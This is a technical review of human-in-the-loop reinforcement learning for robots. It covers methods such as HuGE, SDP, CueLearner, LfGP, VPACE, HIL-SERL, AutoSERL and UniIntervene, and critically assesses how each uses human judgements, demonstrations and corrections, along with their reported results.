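2. A network called the goal selector learns from these answers to estimate f(s,g), the distance from state s to goal g. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with the smaller distance winning.
3. The algorithm picks a visited state, the "breadcrumb", favouring those with a small estimated distance.
4. The agent travels towards the breadcrumb using its current policy. When it arrives, gets stuck or runs out of time, it takes random actions, which may carry it somewhere new.
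5. The policy trains on the recorded attempts. If the agent took action a in state s and later reached state s', the algorithm treats a as a correct action for getting from s to s', whatever the agent was aiming for at the time.

The last step is called hindsight relabelling. A robot that sets out for the kitchen and ends up in the hall has still recorded a way to reach the hall. The policy then learns by supervised learning, as in behaviour cloning, except that the agent supplies the demonstrations.

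In step 3, the probability of choosing state s is proportional to exp(−αf(s,g)), where α sets how strongly the goal selector's estimates influence the choice. Suppose three states have estimated distances of 1, 2 and 3. With α = 1, the algorithm picks them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. With α = 5, it picks the nearest 99% of the time, and with α = 0, it picks each state equally often.

People can answer whenever they like, since the agent keeps exploring with the latest goal selector. In a small simulated maze called Four Rooms, asking people more often reduced the steps the agent needed but required more answers. Asking five questions at a time worked about as well as asking 20 or 100, but asking only one worked much worse. Training a goal selector took 40–59% fewer answers than an earlier method in which a person directly picks the state to aim for.

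### Do wrong answers only slow it down?

Torne and colleagues claim that wrong answers slow exploration but that the policy still converges to the optimal one. The main argument for this, which is sound, is that no human answer appears in the policy's training loss. If people wrongly favour a dead end, the agent explores it and correctly learns how to get there, whereas an agent that used the same answers as a reward would learn to stay there.

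The researchers tested the claim in Four Rooms by adding random noise to the distances behind a simulated person's answers. In one test, the noise was of size 1, while the distance from start to goal was about 1.6. The goal selector came to favour three places, only one of which was the goal, but the policy still learned to reach the goal. It needed more steps as the noise increased. HuGE also succeeded, though more slowly, when the researchers stopped training the goal selector partway through.

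But the slowdown has no upper limit. Suppose the goal selector reverses the three distances above, giving the state nearest the goal a distance of 3. With α = 5, the algorithm would return to that state about once in 22,000 tries. Collecting many answers tends to cancel out random errors, but not a mistake that everyone makes. In Four Rooms, the start is at the bottom right and the goal is at the top right, but the route runs through the two rooms on the left. People who judged by straight-line distance would keep sending the agent to the wall between start and goal. The noise tests don't cover errors of this kind.

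The answers still influence the policy through the data it copies, because the policy can learn to reach only states the agent has visited, or states similar enough for the network to generalise to. "Optimal" here means ending the episode at the goal, so a roundabout route counts as much as a direct one.

HuGE got closer to the goal than a baseline that learned a reward from comparisons in all six simulated tasks. The average remaining distance in a kitchen task was 0.67 for HuGE and 3.43 for the baseline, and in block stacking it was 0.0 for HuGE and 6.5 for the baseline. It's hard to credit this to HuGE's tolerance of errors, because a program answered the comparisons. In block stacking, the baseline's learning algorithm did about as badly (6.6) when it received the program's underlying reward directly. The baseline also lacked PEBBLE's exploration phase and relabelling.

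HuGE also requires a goal that someone can specify as a state, which rules out teaching a robot to walk in a particular style. It needs a way to reset the scene between attempts, and random actions must have a reasonable chance of making progress without ruining the attempt.

### Volunteers and real robots

In a test with untrained people, 109 volunteers in 13 countries gave 2,678 answers through a web page. The volunteers were acquaintances of the research team and mostly had degrees. Each was asked for about 30 answers, which took around two minutes, and could skip hard pairs. A simulated robot arm had to open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet in turn. The agent learned faster than with answers from the program, perhaps because people judged by more than the simple distance formula it used. It also did better than with 1,670 answers from four people, but the larger group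 gave 60% more answers, so this doesn't show that a varied crowd is better.

On a real robot arm, HuGE learned to pick up and place an object with about 130 answers. Training took 20 hours according to the paper's main text and 30 according to its appendix. HuGE also learned to draw the letter U with 150 answers in six hours. One person gave the answers for each task. Random exploration made drawing difficult because every stray mark stays on the board and spoils the attempt, so Torne and colleagues had to limit the random actions to a few at a time.

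Both tasks began with five imperfect demonstrations because learning from scratch would have taken too long. The policy started by copying them, so here poor human data could affect the policy directly, at least at first. The goal selector also learned from them, assuming that later states in a demonstration are closer to the goal. A 12-step demonstration has 13 states, which give 78 comparisons, though some will be wrong if the demonstrator backtracked after a mistake.

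### Ratings that depend on the learner's skill

A judgement can also become wrong over time. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided the green squares. They told each participant that the dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and its first two runs matched this description. On the third run, every dog took the same detour, which avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest route.

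Participants rated the first step of that detour on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was +9.8 for dogs that had been bad, −18.3 for those that had been alright and −10.8 for those that had been good. An algorithm that stored the positive ratings and reused them after the dog had learned the short route would push the dog back towards the detour.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such ratings resemble the advantage, but the match is only approximate. When a dog always takes the detour, taking it again has an advantage of zero, but people still punished it. The researchers' algorithm, COACH, treats each rating as an estimate of the current advantage and adjusts the policy immediately. One of the researchers used it to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours in under two minutes each.

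An earlier method, TAMER, treats ratings as fixed scores for actions, so rewarding an action can make the agent less likely to repeat it. MacGlashan and colleagues used many rapid rewards to teach a robot to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once more for this, and it started driving. The single reward was smaller than the earlier burst, so it lowered the estimated score for staying still below the score for moving.

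HuGE's question should be less prone to this problem, because the agent's skill doesn't affect which of two states is nearer the goal. Comparisons of clips should also be less affected than ratings, since the person judges both clips at the same time and by the same standard.

### SDP: a blanket label for poor data

Early in training, many comparisons only teach the reward model that random movement is bad. *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) presents SDP (Sub-optimal Data Pre-training), a method that teaches the model this without human feedback. SDP takes 50,000 transitions from a random policy and labels each with the lowest reward the task can give, which was zero in the paper's tests. It trains the reward model on these labels and puts the transitions in the replay buffer. The agent then practises briefly, so that people's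 first comparisons are about new behaviour.

Muslimani and Taylor tested SDP with PEBBLE and three related algorithms on nine simulated tasks. SDP significantly improved learning speed or final performance in 23 of the 36 combinations of algorithm and task, and never made either significantly worse. On a walking task with 100 comparisons, adding SDP raised PEBBLE's average score from 174 to 490. The versions without SDP had the same random data, so the gain came from how SDP used it. In a study with 16 people, SDP also beat PEBBLE on two balancing tasks, with 40 and 48 comparisons.

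Labelling every step with zero reward is safe only if nearly every step earns close to the minimum. This was true of random behaviour in the tasks where the researchers checked the true rewards. SDP failed when they instead gave the zero label to data from a fully trained agent.

Most real collections of failed attempts fall somewhere in between. Suppose a robot carries a cup safely across a room and drops it at the end. If the true reward comes only on completion, zero is the correct label for every step, and the critic can still learn that carrying the cup was useful. If the task rewards progress, zero is wrong for most of the attempt and trains the reward model to give careful carrying no reward. The minimum reward can also be far from typical. If a collision gives a reward of −10 and an ordinary step gives 0, labelling a random walk with −10 would be wrong for almost every step.

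Later comparisons can partly repair the damage, because PEBBLE's relabelling replaces the invented zeros with the reward model's current estimates. When Muslimani and Taylor kept the zeros fixed in a test, performance was worse.

### CueLearner: advice on how to change an action

A comparison shows which attempt was better but not what to do differently. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) uses relative feedback, such as "more to the left", so a person can indicate how to improve an action without knowing the best one. A network learns to predict the correction for any state and action. The algorithm adds the predicted correction to the agent's action, predicts a correction for the new action, and repeats until the changes become small or it reaches a limit.

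During training, the agent follows the corrected actions in every second episode, and the results go into its replay buffer. The guidance stops after a set number of episodes. As in HuGE, human input affects the agent's experience but not its objective. Unlike HuGE, CueLearner needs a reward from the environment.

In simulated billiards, 500 to 1,000 pieces of feedback cut the number of training steps by about a third. The same speed-up required five times as many labels that only marked actions as good or bad. In a task where a four-legged robot had to reach a goal without collisions, reinforcement learning alone was ineffective, but 350 to 500 pieces of relative feedback were enough. It took almost ten times as many good-or-bad labels, but only 50 to 100 demonstrated actions, probably because simply heading for the goal works well there. Programs supplied the feedback in these comparisons.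 The researchers also gave 500 pieces of feedback themselves in under 40 minutes, and the resulting policy steered a real robot through obstacle courses with few collisions.

Schiavi and colleagues also used the corrections to adapt a finished policy. Here, errors directly affect the robot's behaviour because the correcting network stays in control. The method worked for a small change. Rotating the robot's distance sensor by 15° cut its success rate from 93% to 72%, and 500 pieces of feedback raised it to 82%. But in a very different building, corrections of up to 180° lowered success from 68% to 61% and raised collisions from 4% to 21%. A route-planning program with the same freedom to correct the policy reached 93% success, so the learned corrections caused the poor results.

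## Auxiliary tasks taught by demonstration: Learning from Guided Play

HuGE and CueLearner steer exploration with human judgements of what the agent has done. Learning from Guided Play (LfGP) instead uses demonstrations of simple skills, such as reaching for a block or opening the gripper, which the agent practises alongside its main task. LfGP addresses a problem in adversarial imitation learning, where an agent rewarded for resembling an expert can settle into behaviour that looks partly right but never completes the task.

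### How partial resemblance traps the agent

Adversarial imitation learning needs demonstrations but no reward from the environment. It trains a network called a discriminator to estimate the probability, D, that a state and action came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent learns by reinforcement learning from a reward based on this estimate, often log D − log(1 − D). This reward is 2.2 when D is 90%, 0 when it is 50% and −2.2 when it is 10%.

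*Learning from Guided Play* (Ablett, Chan and Kelly, 2022) uses a six-state model of block stacking to show what can go wrong. The expert reaches for the first block, grasps it, lifts it, carries it to the second block and stays there. The discriminator is perfect, so the agent gets +1 whenever it does what the expert did in the same state and −1 otherwise. An episode lasts five steps, so copying the expert throughout would earn 5.

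In its first episode, the agent takes a shortcut, moving its empty gripper straight to the second block. It loses 1 for that move but gains 1 for each of the four steps it stays there, for a total of 3. In each of the next two episodes, it correctly reaches for the first block but drops it and has to start again, for a total of −1. The critic's value estimate is now 0.49 for the shortcut and 0.13 for reaching for the first block, so the agent goes back to the shortcut. It has never earned the reward for the full sequence, and it has learned to avoid the states that lead there. More accurate rewards wouldn't help, since the discriminator already makes no errors.

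The same thing happened on a simulated robot arm with Discriminator Actor-Critic (DAC), a leading adversarial method. The arm was supposed to put a blue block on a green one. It learned to hover near the green block, as the expert does at the end of the task, but never learned to grasp the blue one.

### Separate policies and a scheduler

LfGP adds expert data for auxiliary tasks. For stacking, these are opening the gripper, closing it, reaching, lifting, and moving an object. Each task, including the main one, has its own discriminator output, critic and policy, though the policies and critics share their first two network layers. A scheduler selects which policy controls the arm. An episode lasts 18 seconds, or 360 time steps, and the scheduler can switch policies eight times at equal intervals. In half the episodes it selects tasks at random, with a 50% chance of the main task and an equal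 share of the rest for each auxiliary task. In the other half it follows a handwritten sequence, such as reach, lift, stack, open gripper.

Every transition goes into one replay buffer, and every policy learns from all of it. The buffer doesn't need to store a reward, because each discriminator can score the transition for its own task. If the lifting policy raises the block, the stacking critic learns from that transition how useful raising the block is for stacking.

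This solves the problem in the six-state model. Suppose the agent also has demonstrations of an auxiliary task that consists only of reaching, grasping and lifting. Hovering over the second block isn't part of that task, so the auxiliary policy gets −1 for it and isn't rewarded for taking the shortcut. When the scheduler runs this policy, the agent visits the states it had been avoiding, and the main critic can learn their correct values.

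LfGP therefore deliberately fills its buffer with behaviour that is poor by the main task's standard. As in RLPD, the main policy learns from this behaviour through its critic instead of copying it.

### Results on four block tasks

Ablett and colleagues tested LfGP on stacking a block, unstacking two blocks and restacking them in the other order, bringing a block to a marked zone, and inserting a block into a slot with less than a millimetre to spare. They used 1,000 expert state-action pairs per task, equivalent to 50 seconds of movement. Each main task and its auxiliary tasks therefore had 6,000 pairs in total, except insertion, which had 7,000 because it also used bringing as an auxiliary task. They compared LfGP with DAC, behaviour cloning on the main task alone, and a version of behaviour cloning that learned all the tasks. To keep the comparison fair, they gave the single-task methods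 the same total amount of data, all from the main task. They also gave every method some extra examples of final states.

LfGP matched the expert on stacking, restacking and insertion, and the other methods did much worse. On bringing, LfGP fell slightly short of the expert and did as well as single-task cloning. DAC did very poorly on all four tasks, although its return on insertion eventually began to rise, so longer training might have helped there. Each result is an average over five runs. The cloning baselines were strong because the researchers trained them for as many updates as LfGP. Cloning did dramatically worse when they stopped training early, which is the more common practice.

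Auxiliary data can also be reused across tasks, so LfGP needs about 10,500 distinct pairs for all four main tasks, including some gripper data specific to each task, compared with 25,000 for the single-task methods. In further tests on stacking, LfGP still reached expert level with half the data, or with only every twentieth time step, though it learned more slowly. The drawback is the amount of experience required. The agents trained for 2 million steps (4 million for insertion), which would take 28 hours (56 for insertion) on a real arm at the same speed.

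Good demonstrations can still teach the wrong thing, as the gripper recordings show. If each recording starts with the expert opening its gripper, the expert is never holding a block when it does. An agent trained on such recordings carried the blue block to the right place above the green one, but when the scheduler switched to opening the gripper, the agent moved the block away before letting go, because that better matched the recordings. The researchers fixed this by running other tasks for the first 45 steps of each recording, so that the expert was sometimes holding a block when it had to open the gripper.

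### Experts that were not people

The experts in these tests were policies that Ablett and colleagues had trained with Scheduled Auxiliary Control, the 2018 method whose scheduler LfGP borrows. That method needs a reward function for each task, and they report that many of these functions were complex and took significant effort to tune. LfGP is meant to spare people this effort, but the experiments don't show that it succeeds with human demonstrations.

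A trained policy behaves much more consistently than a group of people. A discriminator learns whatever separates the recordings from the agent's behaviour, and in human recordings that could include hesitation, detours and personal habits. If half the lifting demonstrations were clumsy, the lifting policy would earn rewards for clumsy lifting. This might matter less for an auxiliary task than for the main one, since a clumsy lift still gets the block off the table, but LfGP's experiments don't test this. Someone must also choose the skills in advance, and demonstrators must record each one separately.

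### VPACE: learning from examples of success

In a sequel, *Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples for Learning without Rewards or Demonstrations*, Ablett, Chan and colleagues (2024) replaced demonstrations with examples of completed tasks. For the lifting task, an example is a state in which the gripper is holding a block in the air. It doesn't show how the block got there, so a clumsy demonstrator and a skilled one can supply equally good examples.

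The VPACE method keeps the auxiliary tasks and the scheduler, but its main version has no discriminator. Instead, it gives example states a fixed reward of 0.1 and every state in the agent's buffer a reward of −0.1. It takes half of each training batch from the examples, as RLPD does with demonstrations. It treats success as lasting forever, so with a discount factor γ of 0.99, the value of success is 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, which is the highest value any state can have.

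Ordinary Bellman updates don't enforce this limit. If the critic wrongly estimates the next state's value at 15, the target for the current state is −0.1 + 0.99 × 15 = 14.75, and the critic learns another impossible value. The auxiliary tasks made such errors worse because they fill the buffer with transitions from several policies, so the main critic must estimate the value of its own policy's actions in states where that policy may never have acted. LfGP had already suffered from exploding values. Several general remedies were tried, including a well-known method that lowers the critic's estimates for untried actions, but all of them reduced final performance.

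VPACE penalises only values outside the possible range. It adds this term to the critic's loss, averaged over the agent's buffer:

λ × [max(Q(s,a) − Q_max, 0)² + max(Q_min − Q(s,a), 0)²].

Q_max is the critic's current average value for the example states, and Q_min is the lowest reward divided by 1 − γ, here −10. If the example states average 8 and λ is set to 10, as in the paper, a value of 9.5 adds 10 × 1.5² = 22.5 to the loss, while any value between −10 and 8 adds nothing. Q_max comes from the critic itself, but it is fairly well anchored because the target for an example state depends only on that state's own reward and value. RLPD's layer normalisation also bounds the critic, but that bound depends on the size of the network's weights and is unrelated to the value of success.

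Ablett and colleagues checked the critic's values on the restacking task after 500,000 steps. With auxiliary tasks and no penalty, the average value exceeded the examples' average at every step of the episode. With the penalty, no value exceeded the examples' average. The penalty greatly improved performance on many of the harder tasks and didn't reduce it on any. Without the penalty, adding auxiliary tasks could produce a worse final policy than training on the main task alone. Changing λ to 1 or 100 made almost no difference.

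Accurate values weren't always necessary, though. On many tasks with a simulated hand, the critic's values far exceeded the limit, but the agent sometimes did reasonably well. On the most complicated tasks, the penalty wasn't enough by itself, and the agent needed auxiliary tasks too.

The main tests used 200 examples per task. Using 100 worked about as well, but using 10 slowed learning and lowered final performance. Adding steps from full expert trajectories reduced peak performance on restacking, especially without auxiliary tasks. The researchers suspect the agent was again collecting rewards for resembling the expert partway through the task, though they tested the added steps on only one task, using trajectories from trained policies.

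VPACE's examples for the simulated hand came from human recordings. For two tasks on a real arm, people provided examples by moving the arm into successful positions by hand. VPACE learned to open a drawer in about 100 minutes and a door in about 200, while the same algorithm without auxiliary tasks or the penalty solved neither. None of the tests included wrong examples. A half-open door labelled as a success would earn the full reward, and the penalty would not correct this.

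### Auxiliary tasks that only shape features

"Auxiliary task" often means something else in machine learning. The survey *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025) describes auxiliary tasks as a way to shape a network's representations, the internal features it computes from its input. For example, a robot's network might learn to predict the next camera image as well as the next action. The image prediction task never controls the robot, so it can help the network learn more from its data but can't directly lead the robot into new situations.

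LfGP and VPACE help mainly by changing the data the agent collects. In one test on stacking, LfGP trained all its policies but let only the main one act. The auxiliary tasks could still shape the shared layers, but the agent did worse than with any of the schedulers, including a purely random one. In VPACE, sharing layers between tasks substantially hurt performance, so each task has its own networks. The main policy can therefore benefit from the others only through the experience they collect.

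Feature-shaping tasks can still help reinforcement learning. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) tested them, without human data, on problems where an agent must keep track of a hidden state. On one of the harder problems, predicting an informative part of the next observation raised the reward slightly, from 0.90 to 0.93, and raised it more under unfamiliar conditions, from 0.61 to 0.80. On easier problems, a different prediction task did not raise the reward and sometimes lowered it.

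Most recent work with human data shapes features, and much of it uses imitation without reinforcement learning. *GazeAct* (2026) records where people look while they operate a robot and trains the policy's visual attention to match. Success was higher on every task with real gaze than with attention targets that were estimated automatically, placed at the centre of the image, or spread evenly over it. *GABRIL* (2025) also uses gaze, to stop a policy from relying on details that merely accompany the right action. In *SoTa* (2026), a robot with touch sensors learns to predict which phase of a task it is in. Adding 150 human demonstrations per task to this training raised success in all five unfamiliar test conditions, probably because people handled more varied objects than the robot did.

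Few tests from 2025 or 2026 use human data for auxiliary tasks that change what the agent experiences. *DexMachina* (2025) comes close. It gives simulated robot hands extra rewards for following demonstrated motions and contacts, which affects what they try. The extra rewards alone helped on some tasks but not consistently, and the clear gains came from combining them with a curriculum, which makes training harder over time. *UniIntervene* (2026) has a separate recovery policy that takes control when the main policy seems likely to fail, and it adds the resulting transitions to the replay buffer. The recovery policy learns by copying segments of earlier runs, and a person can still take over when it fails.

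## Human corrections during robot training: HIL-SERL

In RLPD and LfGP, the demonstrations are all collected before training, so they may not cover the mistakes the agent later makes. In HIL-SERL (Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning), a person stays beside the robot during training, ready to take over. Luo, Xu and colleagues built it at UC Berkeley as an extension of SERL and described it in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which *Science Robotics* published in 2025.

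### A training run

The operator first moves the arm by remote control to record about 200 examples of the completed task and 1,000 of the task not yet completed, which takes around five minutes. As in SERL, a classifier trained on the camera images then supplies a sparse reward. The classifier is usually right more than 95% of the time, and the operator can record extra examples of the cases it gets wrong.

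Next, the operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and then live training starts. The policy chooses ten actions a second using the camera images and the arm's own sensors. The operator watches with a hand on a SpaceMouse, a device for steering in three dimensions. When they use it, their action replaces the policy's, and they can take over several times in one episode.

The learning algorithm is RLPD with two additions. A network pretrained on ordinary photographs processes the images, so the robot doesn't have to learn to see from scratch. A separate critic selects whether to open the gripper, close it or leave it alone, because a policy built for continuous movements handles such discrete choices poorly.

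### Two buffers

Like RLPD, HIL-SERL draws half of each batch from a demonstration buffer and half from a reinforcement learning (RL) buffer of live experience. The agent's own transitions go only into the RL buffer, while the person's corrections go into both.

Suppose the operator records 20 demonstrations of 100 steps each, then controls 2,000 of the first 10,000 steps of live training. The demonstration buffer now holds 4,000 steps, all human, and the RL buffer holds 10,000, of which 20% are human. The average batch is therefore 60% human data, and corrections alone make up 35% of it. If the corrections went only into the RL buffer, they would make up 10%.

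The corrections keep much of this weight after the person stops intervening. Training on one task, inserting a memory card, took 32,000 transitions. If the person in the example made no more corrections before training ended, corrections would be 6% of the live steps but still 28% of each batch. Each correction step would be nine times as likely to be drawn as one of the agent's own steps.

Every correction gets this extra weight, even a bad one. Luo and colleagues say their algorithm weights human data by its relevance to the current policy. The sampling rule doesn't do this, so any such weighting has to come from the critic, as in RLPD.

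### Results

Luo and colleagues trained policies for 12 tasks, including fitting parts into a computer motherboard, assembling an IKEA shelf, installing a car dashboard with two arms, and threading a timing belt over pulleys. Every policy succeeded in all 100 of its test trials, although a policy that fails 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of doing so. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours per task, except for the timing belt, which took 6 hours.

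Policies trained by imitation succeeded 49.7% of the time on average, ranging from 95% at clipping a cable into place to 2% on the timing belt task. They took an average of 9.6 seconds to complete a task, compared with 5.4 for HIL-SERL. Reinforcement learning can produce policies that are faster than the people who taught them because the discount factor makes earlier success worth more, whereas training a policy to copy people doesn't reward speed. On the memory card task, γ was 0.97 and the average time fell from 8.3 seconds to 4.8. At ten actions a second, a success 8.3 seconds away is worth 8% of its full value, and one 4.8 seconds away is worth 23%.

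For ten of the tasks, the imitation baseline was HG-DAgger. The researchers gave it the same number of demonstrations and training episodes as HIL-SERL and aimed for a similar number of interventions per episode. They didn't match the number of steps under human control, but HG-DAgger probably received at least as much human data, because its policies kept needing frequent help and the total length of the interventions didn't reliably fall. HIL-SERL's advantage therefore seems to come from reinforcement learning rather than extra human data.

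The remaining two tasks, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object in a pan, are hard to correct midway. The baselines imitated 50 demonstrations of the Jenga task and 200 of the flipping task. HIL-SERL learned the Jenga task from 30 demonstrations and no corrections. Its 100% success rate, against 8% for cloning, is therefore evidence for RLPD and not for live correction.

### Removing the human data

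The researchers trained further policies on three tasks to find out which kinds of human input mattered.

| Training method | Memory card | Dashboard | Flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations or corrections | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Full HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Even ten times the usual number of demonstrations couldn't replace corrections on the dashboard task, where two arms must grip a panel, lift it together and line up several pins. On the flipping task, demonstrations were enough without corrections. Luo and colleagues conclude that demonstrations and corrections are both crucial, but they didn't test corrections without demonstrations. A person who intervenes heavily in the first few episodes is more or less demonstrating the task, so the initial demonstrations may matter less than they appear to in the table.

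HIL-SERL's large lead over other ways of combining demonstrations with reinforcement learning seems to come from the corrections. In the table, HIL-SERL's own algorithm averaged 49% across the three tasks when it had 200 demonstrations and no corrections. IBRL, which uses a cloned policy alongside the one it is training, averaged slightly more, 57%, with the same human data. Another method, DAPG, pulls the policy towards the demonstrated actions throughout training. It averaged 33%, close to the 31% of plain cloning, as one would expect if the pull kept the policy near the level that imitation alone can reach.

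### When to intervene

Luo and colleagues advise operators to intervene often at first, showing the robot how to complete the task from a variety of states, and less often as it improves. In their experience, the policy learned faster when operators made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. By the end of training, operators no longer intervened.

The HIL-SERL researchers also warn against persistently giving long, infrequent interventions that end in success. These make the critic overestimate values, especially early in training, and can make learning unstable. The researchers report no experiment on this, but the Bellman update suggests how it could happen.

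Suppose the robot misses a slot, and the person takes over and completes the insertion in 40 steps. With γ at 0.97, the person's first action has a value of about 0.30. The robot's own next action from the same state might have a value of zero, because it would have kept pushing in the wrong place. But the critic has been trained only on the person's action in that state, and it may give similar values to both. The update for the robot's move that missed the slot uses the value of the action that the *policy* would take next. The mistake therefore gets a value of about 0.29, and later updates pass some of that value back to the moves that led to it.

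Early in training, the buffers contain few failures that could correct the estimate, and they will still contain few later on if the person always finishes the job. After a short correction, the robot has to continue by itself, and if it fails, the critic gets evidence that reaching this state isn't enough. *ReF-HIL* (2026) also notes that a human rescue can raise the value of the mistakes before it. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) traces the problem to training on all transitions in the same way, and uses the interventions to reassign credit.

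This advice is hard to follow. Luo and colleagues themselves gave long, sparse interventions while their policies were immature, so the warning must be about continuing this for too long, but they give no threshold. Hugging Face's *HIL-SERL Real Robot Training Workflow Guide*, for users of its open-source robotics software, describes learning as very sensitive to the intervention strategy and tells users to expect a few runs before they get it right. It recommends letting the policy explore for a few episodes before intervening, then limiting interventions to quick actions, such as closing the gripper at the right moment, once the robot sometimes succeeds.

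Human corrections can be clumsy even when they are well timed. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) presents SiLRI, a method that constrains the policy in each state according to how uncertain the human interventions are there. SiLRI reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed, which suggests that HIL-SERL could improve considerably by handling imperfect corrections better.

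### How much supervision it takes

In Tech Briefs, Luo recalled having to "babysit the robot for maybe the first 30 percent" of training, after which he could pay less attention. For a run of 1 to 2.5 hours, that is 18 to 45 minutes of close supervision. Several tasks, including the dashboard and the timing belt, also required someone to put the objects back by hand between attempts.

Other groups have needed more human control and had less success with HIL-SERL. *UniIntervene* reports that people controlled the robot for 34% of HIL-SERL's training steps and that the trained policy inserted a memory card in 85% of 20 trials. *UniIntervene++* reports that people controlled 54% of the steps. The worst result is in *BEE* (2026), where, with a small budget of robot data, the operator was in control more than 90% of the time and the final success rate was 0%. BEE itself started from a large pretrained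 robot model, whereas HIL-SERL had to learn the task from scratch, so this mainly shows that HIL-SERL needs a certain amount of practice before it works at all. All three papers were promoting alternatives to HIL-SERL, and their tasks and operators differed from the original ones. But if results depend on the operator's skill, people new to the method may find the Berkeley figures hard to match.

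### Automating the operator

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, looked at why operators step in. Sometimes the arm's movements shrink until it hovers around one spot. Sometimes wrong value estimates repeatedly drive it away from the target, or ordinary exploration takes it towards an obstacle. The arm can also get stuck against the object it is meant to handle.

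AutoSERL addresses these problems using a single demonstration. It compares the gripper's position with a short section of the recorded path, and shifts that section forward along the path over time. If the gripper is more than 2 cm away, AutoSERL guides it to the nearest point of the section, unless this would mean going backwards. If the arm is stuck near the object, AutoSERL moves it to a safe point and replays part of the recording. The resulting transitions go into both buffers, as a person's corrections do.

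On five of six tasks, AutoSERL reached 50 successes in 50 trials at least as quickly as HIL-SERL, which had 20 demonstrations and live human help. Learning to hang up a spoon took 35 minutes of training with AutoSERL and 70 with HIL-SERL. The starting position never varied in these tests, which suits AutoSERL because it follows one recorded path.

Liu and colleagues also found that automatic interventions can go on for too long. When the interventions stayed on throughout training on a drawer-opening task, performance peaked after about 19,500 steps and then declined. AutoSERL normally turns them off permanently after the first successful episode with fewer than ten interventions.

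### UniIntervene

AutoSERL detects trouble from the gripper's position. UniIntervene uses an estimate of progress, V, which rises from 0 at the start of the task to 1 at completion. A low value isn't enough to trigger an intervention, because a robot that is regrasping an object may be about to succeed. UniIntervene therefore calculates a risk from the changes in V over the last eight steps:

R = (1 − V) × Σ 0.9ⁱ × (0.005 − ΔVᵢ),

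where ΔV₀ is the latest change, ΔV₁ the one before it, and so on. The robot is expected to gain at least 0.005 per step. If V has been stuck at 0.3 for eight steps, R is about 0.02. If V has been rising by 0.01 per step, R is negative, and it stays negative if the latest step instead lowers V by 0.01. R also shrinks as the robot nears completion. A network learns to predict this risk, and UniIntervene takes over when the prediction crosses a threshold.

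UniIntervene decides where to send the robot by searching a memory of 120 to 240 earlier recoveries per task. Each entry pairs a state where the robot needed help with a better state that followed. UniIntervene picks the entry most similar to the current situation, and the recovery policy steers the robot towards that entry's better state.

Across five tasks, *UniIntervene* reports an average success rate of 88%, compared with 81% for HIL-SERL. With only 20 test episodes per task, this gap could be due to chance. Human control also fell from 34.3% of training steps to 14.6%, which is more convincing because every task showed a drop of nearly half or more. But these percentages don't count the work done beforehand. The progress estimate needs recordings of successes and failures, and the memory comes from past runs. Recovery is less reliable for kinds of failure the memory doesn't cover, so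 a person still has to watch.

### UniIntervene++

UniIntervene's trigger and recovery policy are fixed before live training, although the main policy's need for help changes as it learns. UniIntervene++, from the same group, learns during training when to help and how. At each decision point, a scheduler chooses between three controllers:

- the policy in training
- trajectory correction, which steers the arm towards a point on a successful demonstration
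- CodePolicy, which follows a plan for the task, built from simple movements and gripper actions, using estimates of where the objects are

The scheduler estimates the future reward from each choice and subtracts a small penalty for using either form of help. At first, it could learn to rely on the helpers and never detect that the policy had improved. To prevent this, the system regularly makes the policy act alone for a while. These periods grow longer if the policy keeps progressing well along the demonstrated path and shorter if it strays.

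*UniIntervene++* reports an average success rate of 89.7% on five tasks, with people controlling 0.77% of the training steps. HIL-SERL succeeded 83.7% of the time with 54% human control, and AutoSERL succeeded 73.7% of the time with 14%. AutoSERL did worse partly because following a recorded path doesn't fix every failure. When its gripper closed on nothing, for example, it returned the arm to the path and carried on without the ring it was supposed to move. CodePolicy could reopen the gripper and try again.

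However, the robot still needed about as much help. Under UniIntervene++, people and automatic controllers together controlled 56% of the training steps, about the same share that people alone controlled under HIL-SERL. The help declined as the policy improved, and on the ring task the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training.

Most of the benefit seems to depend on CodePolicy. In further tests, the full system succeeded 88% of the time at moving a ring and 85% at folding a towel. Removing CodePolicy cut both rates to 0%, because without human help the robot rarely earned a reward. Removing trajectory correction cut them to 50% and 47%. Replacing the learned scheduler with fixed probabilities for choosing between the controllers gave 75% and 80%, so the scheduler contributed less than either CodePolicy or trajectory correction.

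This moves some of the human work from supervising the robot to preparing a suitable plan and a way to locate the objects for each new task. That may be worthwhile when a robot trains for many hours, but a program that can already do much of the task isn't always available. The comparison also doesn't include CodePolicy working alone, so it is unclear how much the trained policy improves on the program that helped train it.

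## Learning from when people intervene: RLIF and GAINS

HIL-SERL stores the corrections people make when they take over and learns from them as training data. RLIF (Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback) instead learns from the takeover itself, which it treats as a sign that the agent had just done something wrong. This works only if people step in at informative moments, and studies from 2026 suggest that their timing is less reliable than RLIF assumes.

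### A penalty for needing help

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) is based on the idea that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. In the paper's example, a self-driving car's safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that copies the driver learns to brake at the last moment, but not how to avoid such situations, which would be better. The timing of the intervention still shows that something went wrong shortly beforehand.

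RLIF gives a reward of −1 to the transition just before a person takes over and 0 to every other transition, so it needs no task reward. It uses the RLPD learning algorithm unchanged, so the person's actions go into the replay buffer but the policy isn't trained to copy them.

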